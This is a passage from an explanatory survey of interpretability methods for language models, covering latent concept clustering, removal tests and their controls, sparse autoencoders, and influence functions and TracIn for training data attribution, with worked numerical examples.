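With the improved prompts, 95.8% of the labels were acceptable. GPT-4o's descriptions of meaning were better than those of human annotators, who were senior computer science students, for 83.2% of clusters, but its syntactic labels were better for only 38.4%. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single expert, who could tell from the questions which label was GPT-4o's.

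A language model can write a plausible label for almost any list of words, so a label is no evidence that the words belong together. It helps to let the model use a label for unclear clusters. Sharma and colleagues' list of labels includes "Unclear Behavioral Role", which applied to 21 clusters. A more basic limitation is that the labelling model, like a human annotator, is given only the words and their contexts. It has no access to the hidden representations, so it may find a connection between the words that had nothing to do with why their vectors were close.

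### How fine-tuning changes the clusters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and natural language inference. They ran the same sentences through each model before and after fine-tuning and grouped each layer's representations into 600 clusters. Many of the original clusters survived in the lower layers, but practically none did in the top layers. In the last layers of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech. In BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, the share reached nearly 84%, compared with at most 23% in the original model.

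After fine-tuning, clusters based on the task's labels dominated the upper layers. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of the word occurrences in it came from positive reviews, and negative if at least 95% came from negative reviews. The original models had no such clusters in any layer. After fine-tuning, they appeared in the final layers of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. This is among the better evidence in this line of work because only the model changed, while the sentences and procedure stayed the same.

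The hate speech models showed the same pattern, but the inference models did not. Durrani and colleagues suspect that clusters of words can't capture how two sentences relate, which inference depends on.

Durrani and colleagues also put words from these clusters in front of test sentences to see whether the predictions changed. Words from the five most effective negative clusters in each of BERT's last three layers changed between 41% and 44% of its positive predictions to negative. In the hate speech version of ALBERT, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of non-toxic predictions to toxic. They see this as a sign that the models rely too heavily on trigger words. That may be right for sentiment, although the figures include no comparison with words from neutral clusters. The hate speech result is weaker evidence of this, since putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence arguably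 makes it harmful.

Yu and colleagues found a similar split by sentiment when they clustered sentences. In the last layer, the share of clusters consisting entirely of positive or entirely of negative sentences was 95% for RoBERTa, 78% for BERT and 67% for Llama 2 Chat. Like most current chat systems, Llama 2 Chat is a decoder, a network that predicts each token from the ones before it, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides.

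Sharma and colleagues studied the code models CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the last of which is a decoder. They used K-means with 350 clusters per layer. Some of CodeBERT's clusters grouped variable names that end in "1", such as "tab1" and "sum1". Others contained the keywords "public", "private" and "protected", or mathematical functions such as "abs", "max" and "floor". A small, shared set of labels covered most clusters in all three models. Clusters matched syntactic tags most often in the early and middle layers, somewhat lower than the layers where matches with grammar peak in BERT. This may be because a code token such as "public" indicates its syntactic role by itself, while an English word often needs its context.

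Fine-tuning CodeBERT changed its clusters in ways that fit the earlier results. Training it to tag code tokens raised the number of clusters that matched a syntactic tag from 328 to 341 of 350, and the number of different tags they matched from 36 to 55. Training it to detect compilation errors lowered these numbers to 306 and 25. Llama 2 (2023) and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (2024) are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026, whose clusters may look different.

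### From a name to a representation

People's ability to name a cluster shows that the model represents what the name describes only if they can't also name groups that arose by chance. Chance can't explain most of the automatic matches, because only very small clusters can match by luck. Suppose that 40% of the words in a sample are proper nouns. A random pair of words would both be proper nouns 16% of the time and a random group of five about 1% of the time, but a random group of 200 would practically never be 90% proper nouns.

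Repetition is a bigger problem, because a cluster of ten occurrences of "quickly" matches "adverb" perfectly, yet a model can produce it just by representing occurrences of the same word similarly. Durrani and colleagues guard against this by counting only clusters with more than five different words. A stricter check would be to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network and subtract the matches found there.

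Nobody can calculate in advance how often human annotators would judge a random cluster meaningful. The BERT annotators' 174 labels include some as broad as "noun", "action" and "named entity", and their sample of rare words from the news probably contained many names, so a random handful of these words might well pass as a meaningful group of named entities. The 87.1% figure would be much more informative alongside the percentage of shuffled clusters judged meaningful when mixed in without the annotators' knowledge, but the study doesn't report this.

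Even a pattern that is not due to chance may come from the texts rather than the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, which are single coordinates of a hidden representation. Within one collection of texts, a neuron's top sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but in another collection they could have an unrelated one. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons. The paper attributes this to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the fact that any common text collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

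The experiments did not involve clusters, which have the advantage of including all their members and not just the most extreme examples. But the argument about narrow text collections still applies. A gap between clusters may exist only because the collection had no sentences to fill it. In news reports, decimals are very often percentages or sums of money. Temperatures, distances and laboratory readings might fall between these two groups and join them, in which case the division would reflect the choice of news text more than it reflects BERT.

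Sajjad and colleagues checked their trends on a second sample of words, but it came from the same news collection as the first, as did BERT ConceptNet's additional sentences. Sharma and colleagues went further by rewriting their programs without changing what they do. They then measured the overlap between old and new clusters as the number of shared members divided by the number in either cluster. The average overlap was about 0.67 after renaming variables and about 0.53 after reordering statements. They call the clusters robust, which seems generous when nearly half the combined membership can change even though the programs still do the same thing. They also tested only one collection of code. A direct test for BERT's decimals would be to take numbers from weather reports or medical papers and see whether they fall in the percentage cluster, in the money cluster or between the two.

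## Whether predictions depend on the clusters, and what each clustering method costs

Even if BERT separates percentages from sums of money in every kind of text, it may never use that distinction to classify a film review. Yu and colleagues designed LACOAT to connect clusters to predictions by explaining each prediction with clusters from the training data. They tested it on sentiment classification, toxic comment detection, part-of-speech tagging and natural language inference.

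### From a prediction to a cluster

LACOAT needs a hierarchical clustering of the training data's hidden representations, with 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task. For each new sentence, it scores every token's contribution to the prediction with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients over 500 steps from a vector of zeros to the token's actual vector. LACOAT keeps the top-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total score. A logistic regression classifier, trained on the clustered vectors, then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. ChatGPT receives the sentence and the contents of the cluster and describes what they have in common. Yu and colleagues left the model's prediction out of the prompt because, when they included it, ChatGPT linked the cluster to the predicted label whether or not the label was right.

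For whole-sentence tasks, searching for important tokens is of little use in the last layer. BERT and similar models add a special classification token to each input and compute the label from that token's last-layer vector, so it gets the highest score. The cluster then consists of the classification tokens of other sentences, and the user sees five of those sentences.

Yu and colleagues tested the steps separately. In the last layer of their BERT-type sentiment models, the most important vector lay in a cluster dominated by the predicted label more than 99% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the model computes the label from that vector. The assignment step was less reliable. On held-out vectors from BERT's last layer, the classifier picked the correct cluster 84% of the time for part-of-speech tagging and 68% for sentiment, so a user would see the wrong cluster in about a third of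 sentiment cases. The correct cluster was among the classifier's top five choices in 94% of sentiment cases, which suggests that many of the errors are probably confusions between similar clusters.

In the user study mentioned earlier, a majority of annotators judged the cluster relevant in 48 of the 50 cases and helpful in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions helped in only 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered in 4, and annotators considered 22 of them accurate. Of the 17 helpful descriptions, 16 were for correct predictions, although users arguably need an explanation most when the model is wrong.

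Four people also rated LACOAT against integrated gradients alone and against Cockatiel, another concept-based method. In their averaged ratings, LACOAT tied with or beat both alternatives in usefulness for 89% of inputs. However, the raters saw LACOAT's output for three layers and only one layer for each alternative.

Sharma and colleagues adapted LACOAT to a model that identifies programming languages. Three researchers judged that the most important token alone explained the prediction in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. In one example, "<" looks like a comparison, but the cluster shows that it opens a block of PHP code. These judgements all assess how plausible the explanations are and do not test whether they are faithful to the model.

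### Removing a cluster's direction

The usual test of faithfulness removes the part of a representation that points in the direction of the cluster's mean vector. If *h* is the representation and *v* the mean of its cluster, the new representation is

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

where h·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |v|² is the squared length of *v*. The model then computes its output from h′. If its confidence in the original label drops sharply, researchers conclude that the prediction depended on the cluster.

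An invented example with two coordinates shows how the test works and what can go wrong. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for every sentence, while the second is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The classifier computes the score (first coordinate) + 1.5 × (second coordinate) − 3 and converts it to a probability of "positive" with 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A favourable review has h = (3, 2), and its cluster has the mean v = (3, 1). Since h·v = 11 and |v|² = 10, the test subtracts 1.1 × (3, 1) from h, which leaves (−0.3, 0.9).

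| Direction removed | What remains of h | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Mean of its own cluster, (3, 1) | (−0.3, 0.9) | −1.95 | 0.12 |
| Mean of a negative cluster, (3, −1) | (0.9, 2.7) | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| Mean of all sentences, (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Own cluster's mean minus the mean of all, (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

Most of the fall from 0.95 to 0.12 comes from losing the first coordinate, which is the same for every sentence and carries no information about sentiment. The fall is therefore not strong evidence that the classifier relies on the cluster. The second coordinate is still 0.9, which indicates praise, and with the first coordinate intact it would give a probability of 0.79. Removing the first coordinate alone also ruins the prediction, because the classifier was trained with it present.

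The last row gives a cleaner test by removing only what distinguishes this cluster from the others, which is the cluster's mean minus the overall mean. The probability then becomes 0.50, as it should when no evidence about sentiment remains. Real models need this correction too, because their vectors lie in a narrow cone and so share a large common component.

### What the random controls show

Yu and colleagues used a cruder version of the test, subtracting the whole mean vector *v* from the classification token's last-layer vector. With RoBERTa, this changed 44.0% of sentiment predictions, 46.4% of toxicity predictions and 8.8% of inference predictions. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length as *v*, which changed 0.14%, 0.13% and 0.55% of predictions, respectively.

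The difference is very large, but a random vector is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to *h*, so subtracting it leaves nearly everything in *h* intact. The formula for h′ has the same problem. A random direction accounts for 1/768 of the squared length of *h* on average, or about 0.13%, whereas a cluster mean whose cosine with *h* is 0.9 accounts for 81%. The control therefore shows only that removing most of a vector does more harm than removing almost none of it. After the subtraction, RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.9% for sentiment and 51.8% for toxicity. Guessing between two equally common labels would do about as well, so the subtraction may have removed all of the vector's content, not just the concept.

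A better control is to remove another cluster's direction, which shares the common component but not the specific content. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, ran both controls on a method that learns concepts from two layers at once. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the task's labels from the sentence representations, and measured its accuracy after each removal. The datasets were film reviews, toxic comments and AG News, which has four news topics.

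| Model and data | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another concept | Assigned concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, films | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% |
| BERT, films | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| BERT, toxicity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| BERT, AG News | 74.6% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 64.9% |
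| Qwen2.5, films | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5, toxicity | 83.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5, AG News | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

Removing the assigned concept had a larger effect than removing another concept in eight of the nine cases, which is evidence that the concepts are specific to their sentences. But the effect is much smaller than the random-direction column suggests. For RoBERTa on AG News, removing another concept caused a drop 70% as large as removing the assigned one, and for Qwen2.5 on toxicity the figure was 72%. Garg and colleagues also favored concepts far from the assigned one when choosing the others, which probably made the control easier to beat.

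The 5.9% accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews is also strange because a probe with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. To be wrong so often, the probe must still be receiving information about sentiment and predicting the opposite label, much as the invented classifier gave 0.12 to a vector that still indicated praise. The removal has produced a vector unlike any in the probe's training data, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the concept contributed. The probe is also not part of the language model, so its errors show what information the representation contains, but not that the model uses it.

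### Cheaper ways to cluster

Hierarchical clustering limits these methods to small datasets, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared it with K-means and the leaders algorithm. The leaders algorithm goes through the vectors in order and adds each one to an existing group if it lies within a fixed distance of that group's first member. Otherwise the vector starts a new group. According to Yu and colleagues, the comparison showed that both alternatives are viable and need fewer computing resources. They add that the correctness of the resulting clusters needs further study, because K-means and the leaders algorithm's fixed distance both tend to produce round clusters and can miss irregular ones. Sharma and colleagues could run hierarchical clustering only on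 smaller subsets of their code, and they cite the same comparison to support using K-means instead.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, propose a third option, which they call VQLC. Vector quantization means replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. VQLC has 400 entries, or codes, and trains two small networks around them while the language model stays unchanged. An encoder turns the hidden representation *h* into a new vector *z* with the same number of coordinates, the quantizer replaces *z* with the nearest code *e*, and a decoder tries to recover *h* from *e* alone. Training minimises

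loss = |h − ĥ|² + 0.25 × |z − e|²

where ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction. The first term rewards codes that preserve information about the original vector. The second keeps the encoder's output close to its code.

Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder unchanged. The codes move by a running average in which each new batch has a weight of 1%. If a code at 2.0 on some coordinate usually receives 100 vectors per batch, and the next 100 average 3.0, the code moves to 2.01. A code that receives no vectors for 100 steps moves to the position of a vector that the current codes fit badly. After training, all vectors assigned to the same code form one latent concept.

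VQLC is close to K-means, except that it clusters in a space it learns and needs only one batch in memory at a time. The learned space seems to add little. When Yu, Garg and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple linear one, the average confidence change for RoBERTa on film reviews fell only from 0.493 to 0.487.

They measured the costs on representations with 2,048 numbers each, from the language model Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights).

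| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000 tokens; failed beyond that |
| K-means | about 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 17.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| VQLC | about 9 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 2.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |

K-means and VQLC ran on graphics processors, while hierarchical clustering was measured in ordinary memory, so their times aren't directly comparable. But hierarchical clustering's failure at larger scales is a limit of the method, which a faster processor wouldn't remove. The gap in memory between K-means and VQLC depends more on the software. The 500,000 vectors take up only about 4 GB at four bytes per number, and versions of K-means that work in batches don't need to hold even that much at once. K-means is already efficient enough for most purposes.

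### Results that are hard to rank

To compare quality, Yu, Garg and colleagues removed each concept's direction with the formula for h′ and measured the change in the model's confidence. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for each task but only prompted Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Each cell lists the results for VQLC, K-means and LACOAT, in that order.

| Model | AG News | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
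| RoBERTa | 0.726 / 0.718 / 0.722 | 0.493 / 0.499 / 0.484 | 0.466 / 0.483 / 0.481 |
| BERT | 0.749 / 0.504 / 0.748 | 0.495 / 0.508 / 0.502 | 0.479 / 0.482 / 0.480 |
| Llama 2 | 0.028 / 0.010 / 0.026 | 0.060 / 0.023 / 0.041 | 0.123 / 0.050 / 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.195 / 0.203 / 0.196 | 0.090 / 0.063 / 0.063 | 0.168 / 0.157 / 0.167 |

VQLC has the largest change in seven cells and K-means in five, but many of the differences are tiny. For RoBERTa and BERT, this may be because the removal erases everything useful in the vector, so that the model gives the same output for every sentence. If the labels are equally common, the average probability of the original prediction would then be one half with two labels and one quarter with four. A model that had been nearly certain would lose a little under 0.50 on film reviews and toxicity and a little under 0.75 on AG News. Nearly all the RoBERTa and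 BERT results are close to these values. The changes are therefore probably about as large as this test can produce, and any method whose mean vector points roughly towards *h* will do equally well.

Llama 2's small confidence changes are also misleading. On AG News, VQLC's removals changed the model's confidence by only 0.028 but changed 35% of its labels. Llama 2 may have spread its probability so thinly over possible answers that a small shift changed the top answer. VQLC did cause the largest confidence change on all three Llama 2 datasets, which is the best evidence in its favour. But the study doesn't report a control that removes a random direction, or a stricter one that removes another concept's direction. The removed direction also comes from the encoder's output, while the test removes it from the model's original vector. The design keeps the two spaces similar but doesn't guarantee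 that a direction means the same thing in both.

Yu, Garg and colleagues then used three language models (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) as judges to rank the concepts for 50 inputs in each of the twelve settings. These rankings measure only plausibility. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, LACOAT in three and K-means in one. Surprisingly, the rankings and the removal test pick the same winner in only three of the twelve settings, which is no better than chance. VQLC won every removal test on Llama 2 but didn't have the best average rank on any dataset with that model. The judges' rankings also agreed poorly with one another on Llama 2's AG News results. Their prompt had a field for each method's name, which could have influenced the rankings if it held the real names.

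### Concepts that connect two layers

VQLC and the older clustering methods treat each layer separately. But a transformer layer mostly adds to the vector it receives, so the same information appears in several neighbouring layers, and separate clusterings will find it again in each. Garg and colleagues instead replace a representation from a lower layer (layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa) with one of 400 codes, and train a decoder to predict the representation in a higher layer (layer 12) from that code. The codes are meant to capture what the model carries forward.

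During training, the quantizer picks at random among the five nearest codes, favouring the closest, so that more of the codebook stays in use. The encoder can only partly change the lower-layer vector, since at least half of its output is the original vector. The decoder also receives the encoder's output before quantization. This improves its predictions, but an accurate prediction of layer 12 therefore doesn't prove that the codes contain the relevant information.

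In the removal test with the probe, the cross-layer method caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 settings, LACOAT's clustering in 3, a single-layer version of the cross-layer method in 2, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in 1 each. The benefit of the second layer varied widely. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell to 5.9% with the cross-layer method and 6.3% with the single-layer one. On toxic comments, it fell to 61.3% with the cross-layer method but stayed at 90.2% with the single-layer one.

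The human study is more convincing. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, but not the sentences themselves, and guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". They were right 78% of the time with the cross-layer concepts and 54% with hierarchical clustering, which is barely better than chance. Guessing the model's output is a stricter task than saying whether an explanation seems helpful, and the model had misclassified about half of the sentences. But the study used only 19 sentences from one dataset, and a word cloud can reveal the predicted label without showing why the model chose it.

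### One cluster or several features

All these methods put each vector in exactly one group. The vector for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" might reflect the genre, praise for the visuals and disappointment with the story, but one group has to cover all three. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so a clustering would need 1,024 groups to separate them all.

A sparse autoencoder instead expresses a hidden representation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, out of many thousands. Training penalises using too many at once. The suspense drama could activate one feature for disappointment and another for the genre, each with its own strength. But a single idea may split across several features, so a reader has to decide which ones belong together. A cluster gives a shorter explanation, but it merges things that the model may treat separately.

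Yu, Garg and colleagues compared VQLC with existing sparse autoencoders for two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. They first grouped tokens by their most active feature and removed each group's mean vector. On Qwen3.5, this changed confidence by 0.338 on AG News (0.444 for VQLC), 0.058 on film reviews (0.296 for VQLC) and 0.093 on toxicity (0.304 for VQLC). But this grouping turns the autoencoder into a clustering method and discards its main advantage.

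They also tried the more natural approach of setting the five most active features to zero and rebuilding the representation from the rest. This gave 0.207, 0.062 and 0.327 on the same datasets, which put the autoencoder slightly ahead on toxicity. On Gemma 3 it was ahead on AG News, with 0.229 against 0.180, and behind on the other two. Where VQLC has the larger effect, the reason may be that it removes more of the vector. A feature can be a good explanation because removing it changes only one specific aspect of a prediction.

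### Stability across seeds, samples and K

An explanation is hard to trust if rerunning the same program produces different clusters. Hierarchical clustering always gives the same result on the same vectors, but LACOAT keeps 20 random occurrences of each word, so a new sample can change the tree of clusters. Yu and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 training examples, the clusters became sparse and no longer formed clear concepts.

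The results of K-means and VQLC depend on their starting points. Yu, Garg and colleagues ran both with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and the confidence changes hardly varied. For RoBERTa on AG News, the spread was 0.003 for VQLC and less than 0.001 for K-means. This doesn't show that the groups themselves were stable. Two runs could divide the same sentences quite differently and still get similar scores if their mean vectors all pointed roughly towards *h*. A direct check would count how often two runs agree on whether to put a pair of word occurrences in the same group, with a correction for chance agreement.

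Scores also change little with K. With 200, 400 and 800 codes, the confidence change for RoBERTa on AG News was 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712. When Garg and colleagues varied K from 50 to 1,200 for the cross-layer method on film reviews, the probe's accuracy after removal stayed between 6% and 12%. Most codes in the larger codebooks were little used. With 1,200 codes, usage was about as varied as if 185 codes had been used equally often. The contents of individual clusters can still change with K.

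The code edits described earlier give the most direct evidence about whether clusters keep the same members. Averaged over all the edits Sharma and colleagues tried, old and new clusters shared about 71% of their combined members. Sparse autoencoders have their own stability problem. Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on it by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

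## How the influence of one training example is defined and estimated

Clusters describe the vectors inside a finished model, but they do not identify the training examples behind a prediction. The most direct way to measure what one example contributed is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train the model again and see what changes. For a training example *z* and a query *q*, the result is

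effect of removing z = (loss on q after training without z) − (loss on q after training on all the data)

A positive effect means that *z* helped.

Measuring influence this way requires one training run per example. Covering all 10,000 training sentences of Han and colleagues' sentiment classifier would take about 14 months at an hour per run. The retrained models could then be reused for any number of queries. But a large language model learns from many millions of texts, and even one extra run may take too much compute.

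Randomness in training increases the number of runs needed. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different losses. This difference can be larger than the effect of deleting a single sentence. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore aims to estimate the average effect over many runs. At five runs per deleted sentence, the sentiment classifier would need 50,000 runs.

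### Deriving the influence function

An influence function uses the derivatives of the trained model's loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example, without retraining the model. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), as part of robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Early applications were small, such as one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which mentions that application, brought the method to neural networks.

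Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(z) for its loss on example *z*. Training on *n* examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) × (L(z₁) + L(z₂) + … + L(zₙ))

At the minimum the gradient ∇R is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further.

Now make one example *z* slightly more important by adding ε × L(z) to the average, where ε is a very small number. The minimum moves from θ to θ + Δ, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

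∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a small movement, ∇R(θ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ) + HΔ, and ∇R(θ) is zero. (The gradient of L(z) also changes a little between θ and θ + Δ, but multiplying that change by ε makes it negligible.) This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, or

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

where H⁻¹, the inverse of H, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. Each example already counts for 1/n in the average, so removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/n. The weights then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).

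The last step carries this movement over to the query. A small movement Δ changes the loss on *q* by ∇L(q)ᵀΔ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The influence score is therefore

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and removing *z* changes the loss on the query by about I(z, q)/n.

Koh and Liang show that the same reasoning applies to editing an example. Replacing *z* with a corrected version *z′* changes the query's loss by about (I(z, q) − I(z′, q))/n. This works for text, even though words can't be changed by infinitely small amounts, because the calculation gradually shifts weight from the old sentence to the new one without changing either.

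### What each factor contributes

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly the training example would still move the weights at the end of training. If the model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, and so is the example's influence. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. In the invented film review figures, this factor is 0.82 for the suspense drama and 0.05 for "we never feel anything for these characters". If both were training examples with vectors of equal length, the gradient of the suspense drama would be about 16 times as long.

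Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. These examples keep the weights from moving far in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but a single example can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose a model has two weights, with loss curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the gradients of both *z* and *q* are (1, 1). The first weight then contributes 1/10 = 0.1 to the score, and the second contributes 1/0.1 = 10.

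In one experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, after deleting the records of most of the young children. Only four children remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, probably because almost no other patients constrained the model's weight for being a child.

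The query's gradient ∇L(q) determines how much each weight change contributes to the score. If removing *z* changes only weights that have no effect on the loss for *q*, the score is zero, however large the changes are.

Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign of a score. In a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. With H⁻¹ included, many images with the same label were harmful. One was a 7 that the classifier represented so differently from the test image that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

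Papers differ in the sign they give these scores. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight. A positive score then marks a harmful example, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula given here and notes the difference in a footnote.

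Han and colleagues also reverse Koh and Liang's sign, but they then standardise the scores, which includes subtracting the mean. At an exact minimum, this subtraction has no effect because the training examples' gradients, and therefore their scores, add up to zero. If training stopped early, the subtraction can turn a small positive score into a negative one.

### A worked example

A simple example is a model that estimates a single number with one weight, θ. The training values are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a value *x* is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 3. The gradient for a value is θ − x, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. If the query is another 2, its loss is ½ and its gradient is 1.

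| Value removed | Gradient | Score I | Predicted change in loss, I/3 | New θ after retraining | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +0.67 | 4 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.33 | 3.5 | +0.63 |
| 6 | −3 | −3 | −1.00 | 1.5 | −0.38 |

The formula gives the right order and signs but the wrong sizes, for two reasons. First, the estimate θ moves one and a half times as far as predicted, because only two values remain to determine it. Second, the loss on the query follows a curve, while the formula approximates it with a straight line. Removing the 6 moves θ from 3 to 1.5, past the query at 2, so part of the improvement is lost.

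Both errors shrink as the data grow. With 1,000 copies of each value, the predicted change from removing a single 1 is within 0.1% of the actual change.

The training value 1 helps the query more than a training value identical to the query does. Both pull the estimate down from 3 towards 2, but the 1 pulls it twice as strongly. An example with a high influence score moves the model in a useful direction, but it need not resemble the query. Readers who expect a list of influential sentences to contain close matches may therefore dismiss correct results.

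### What the formula assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the average loss has second derivatives and is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. They also assume that training has reached this point, which is why the term ∇R(θ) dropped out of the derivation. Training usually stops earlier, but they show that for weights near a minimum, the formula still describes part of a Newton step, a jump to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation of the loss. The rest of the step is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

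The bowl shape matters because the formula divides by curvature. Suppose the estimate in the worked example were the sum of two weights, θ₁ + θ₂. Any pair that adds up to 3 would fit equally well, so the loss would be flat along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, and H would have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the score for the value 1 is 1.99 instead of 2. Damping changes the score so little here because neither gradient points along the flat direction, which isn't guaranteed in a large network.

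The formula also assumes a small change, which is usually reasonable for removing one sentence among 10,000 but not for removing a large group. Because the scores add up, the predicted increase in loss from removing both the 1 and the 2 is 1.00. Retraining without them raises θ to 6 and the loss by 7.50, far more than the two separate retraining effects combined. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms to the formula for this reason.

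Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the minimum and the curvature. The scores can then differ from the results of retraining. The formula also uses only the final weights, so it cannot distinguish an example seen early in training from one seen late, and it treats a model trained in two stages as if its weights were optimal for the data of both stages.

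### Tracing the gradients during training

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the training run itself. When plain gradient descent takes a step on a single example *z*, the weights move by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. The loss on the query then falls by about η × ∇L(q)·∇L(z). Adding this up over all the steps that used *z* gives the total contribution of *z*. In practice nobody knows the queries during training, so TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way:

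TracIn(z, q) = sum over checkpoints of η × ∇L(q)·∇L(z), with both gradients computed at that checkpoint

A positive score means that the example lowered the loss on the query. Computing the score does not require a Hessian or a model that has reached a minimum.

TracIn instead assumes that training steps are small and that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. The idealised version, which uses the exact change in loss at each step, also requires training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this requirement unrealistic. For batches, Garima and colleagues give each example its own share of the first-order estimate. They expect the checkpoint formula to keep its form under other optimisers.

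The choice of checkpoints also matters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint of an image classifier mostly helped identify mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one mostly helped identify mislabelled trucks. In a smaller network, one checkpoint from the middle of training gave estimates closer to the full calculation than the last checkpoint did. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast, because the gradients are small later in training.

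The worked example shows how TracIn differs from an influence function. Suppose that θ starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of the average gradient at each step, so that each value accounts for a third of the movement. With a checkpoint at every step, the scores are:

| Value | TracIn after 10 steps (θ ≈ 1.95) | TracIn after 100 steps (θ ≈ 3) | Influence function, I/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +5.25 | +0.67 |
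| 2 | +0.42 | +2.91 | +0.33 |
| 6 | +1.69 | −6.42 | −1.00 |

During the first ten steps, the 6 did the most to raise θ towards the query at 2, so it has the highest score. Once θ passed 2, every further step lowered its score. If training continues at the minimum, the scores for individual values keep growing even though the model no longer changes, so they don't measure the effect of removing a value from the training data.

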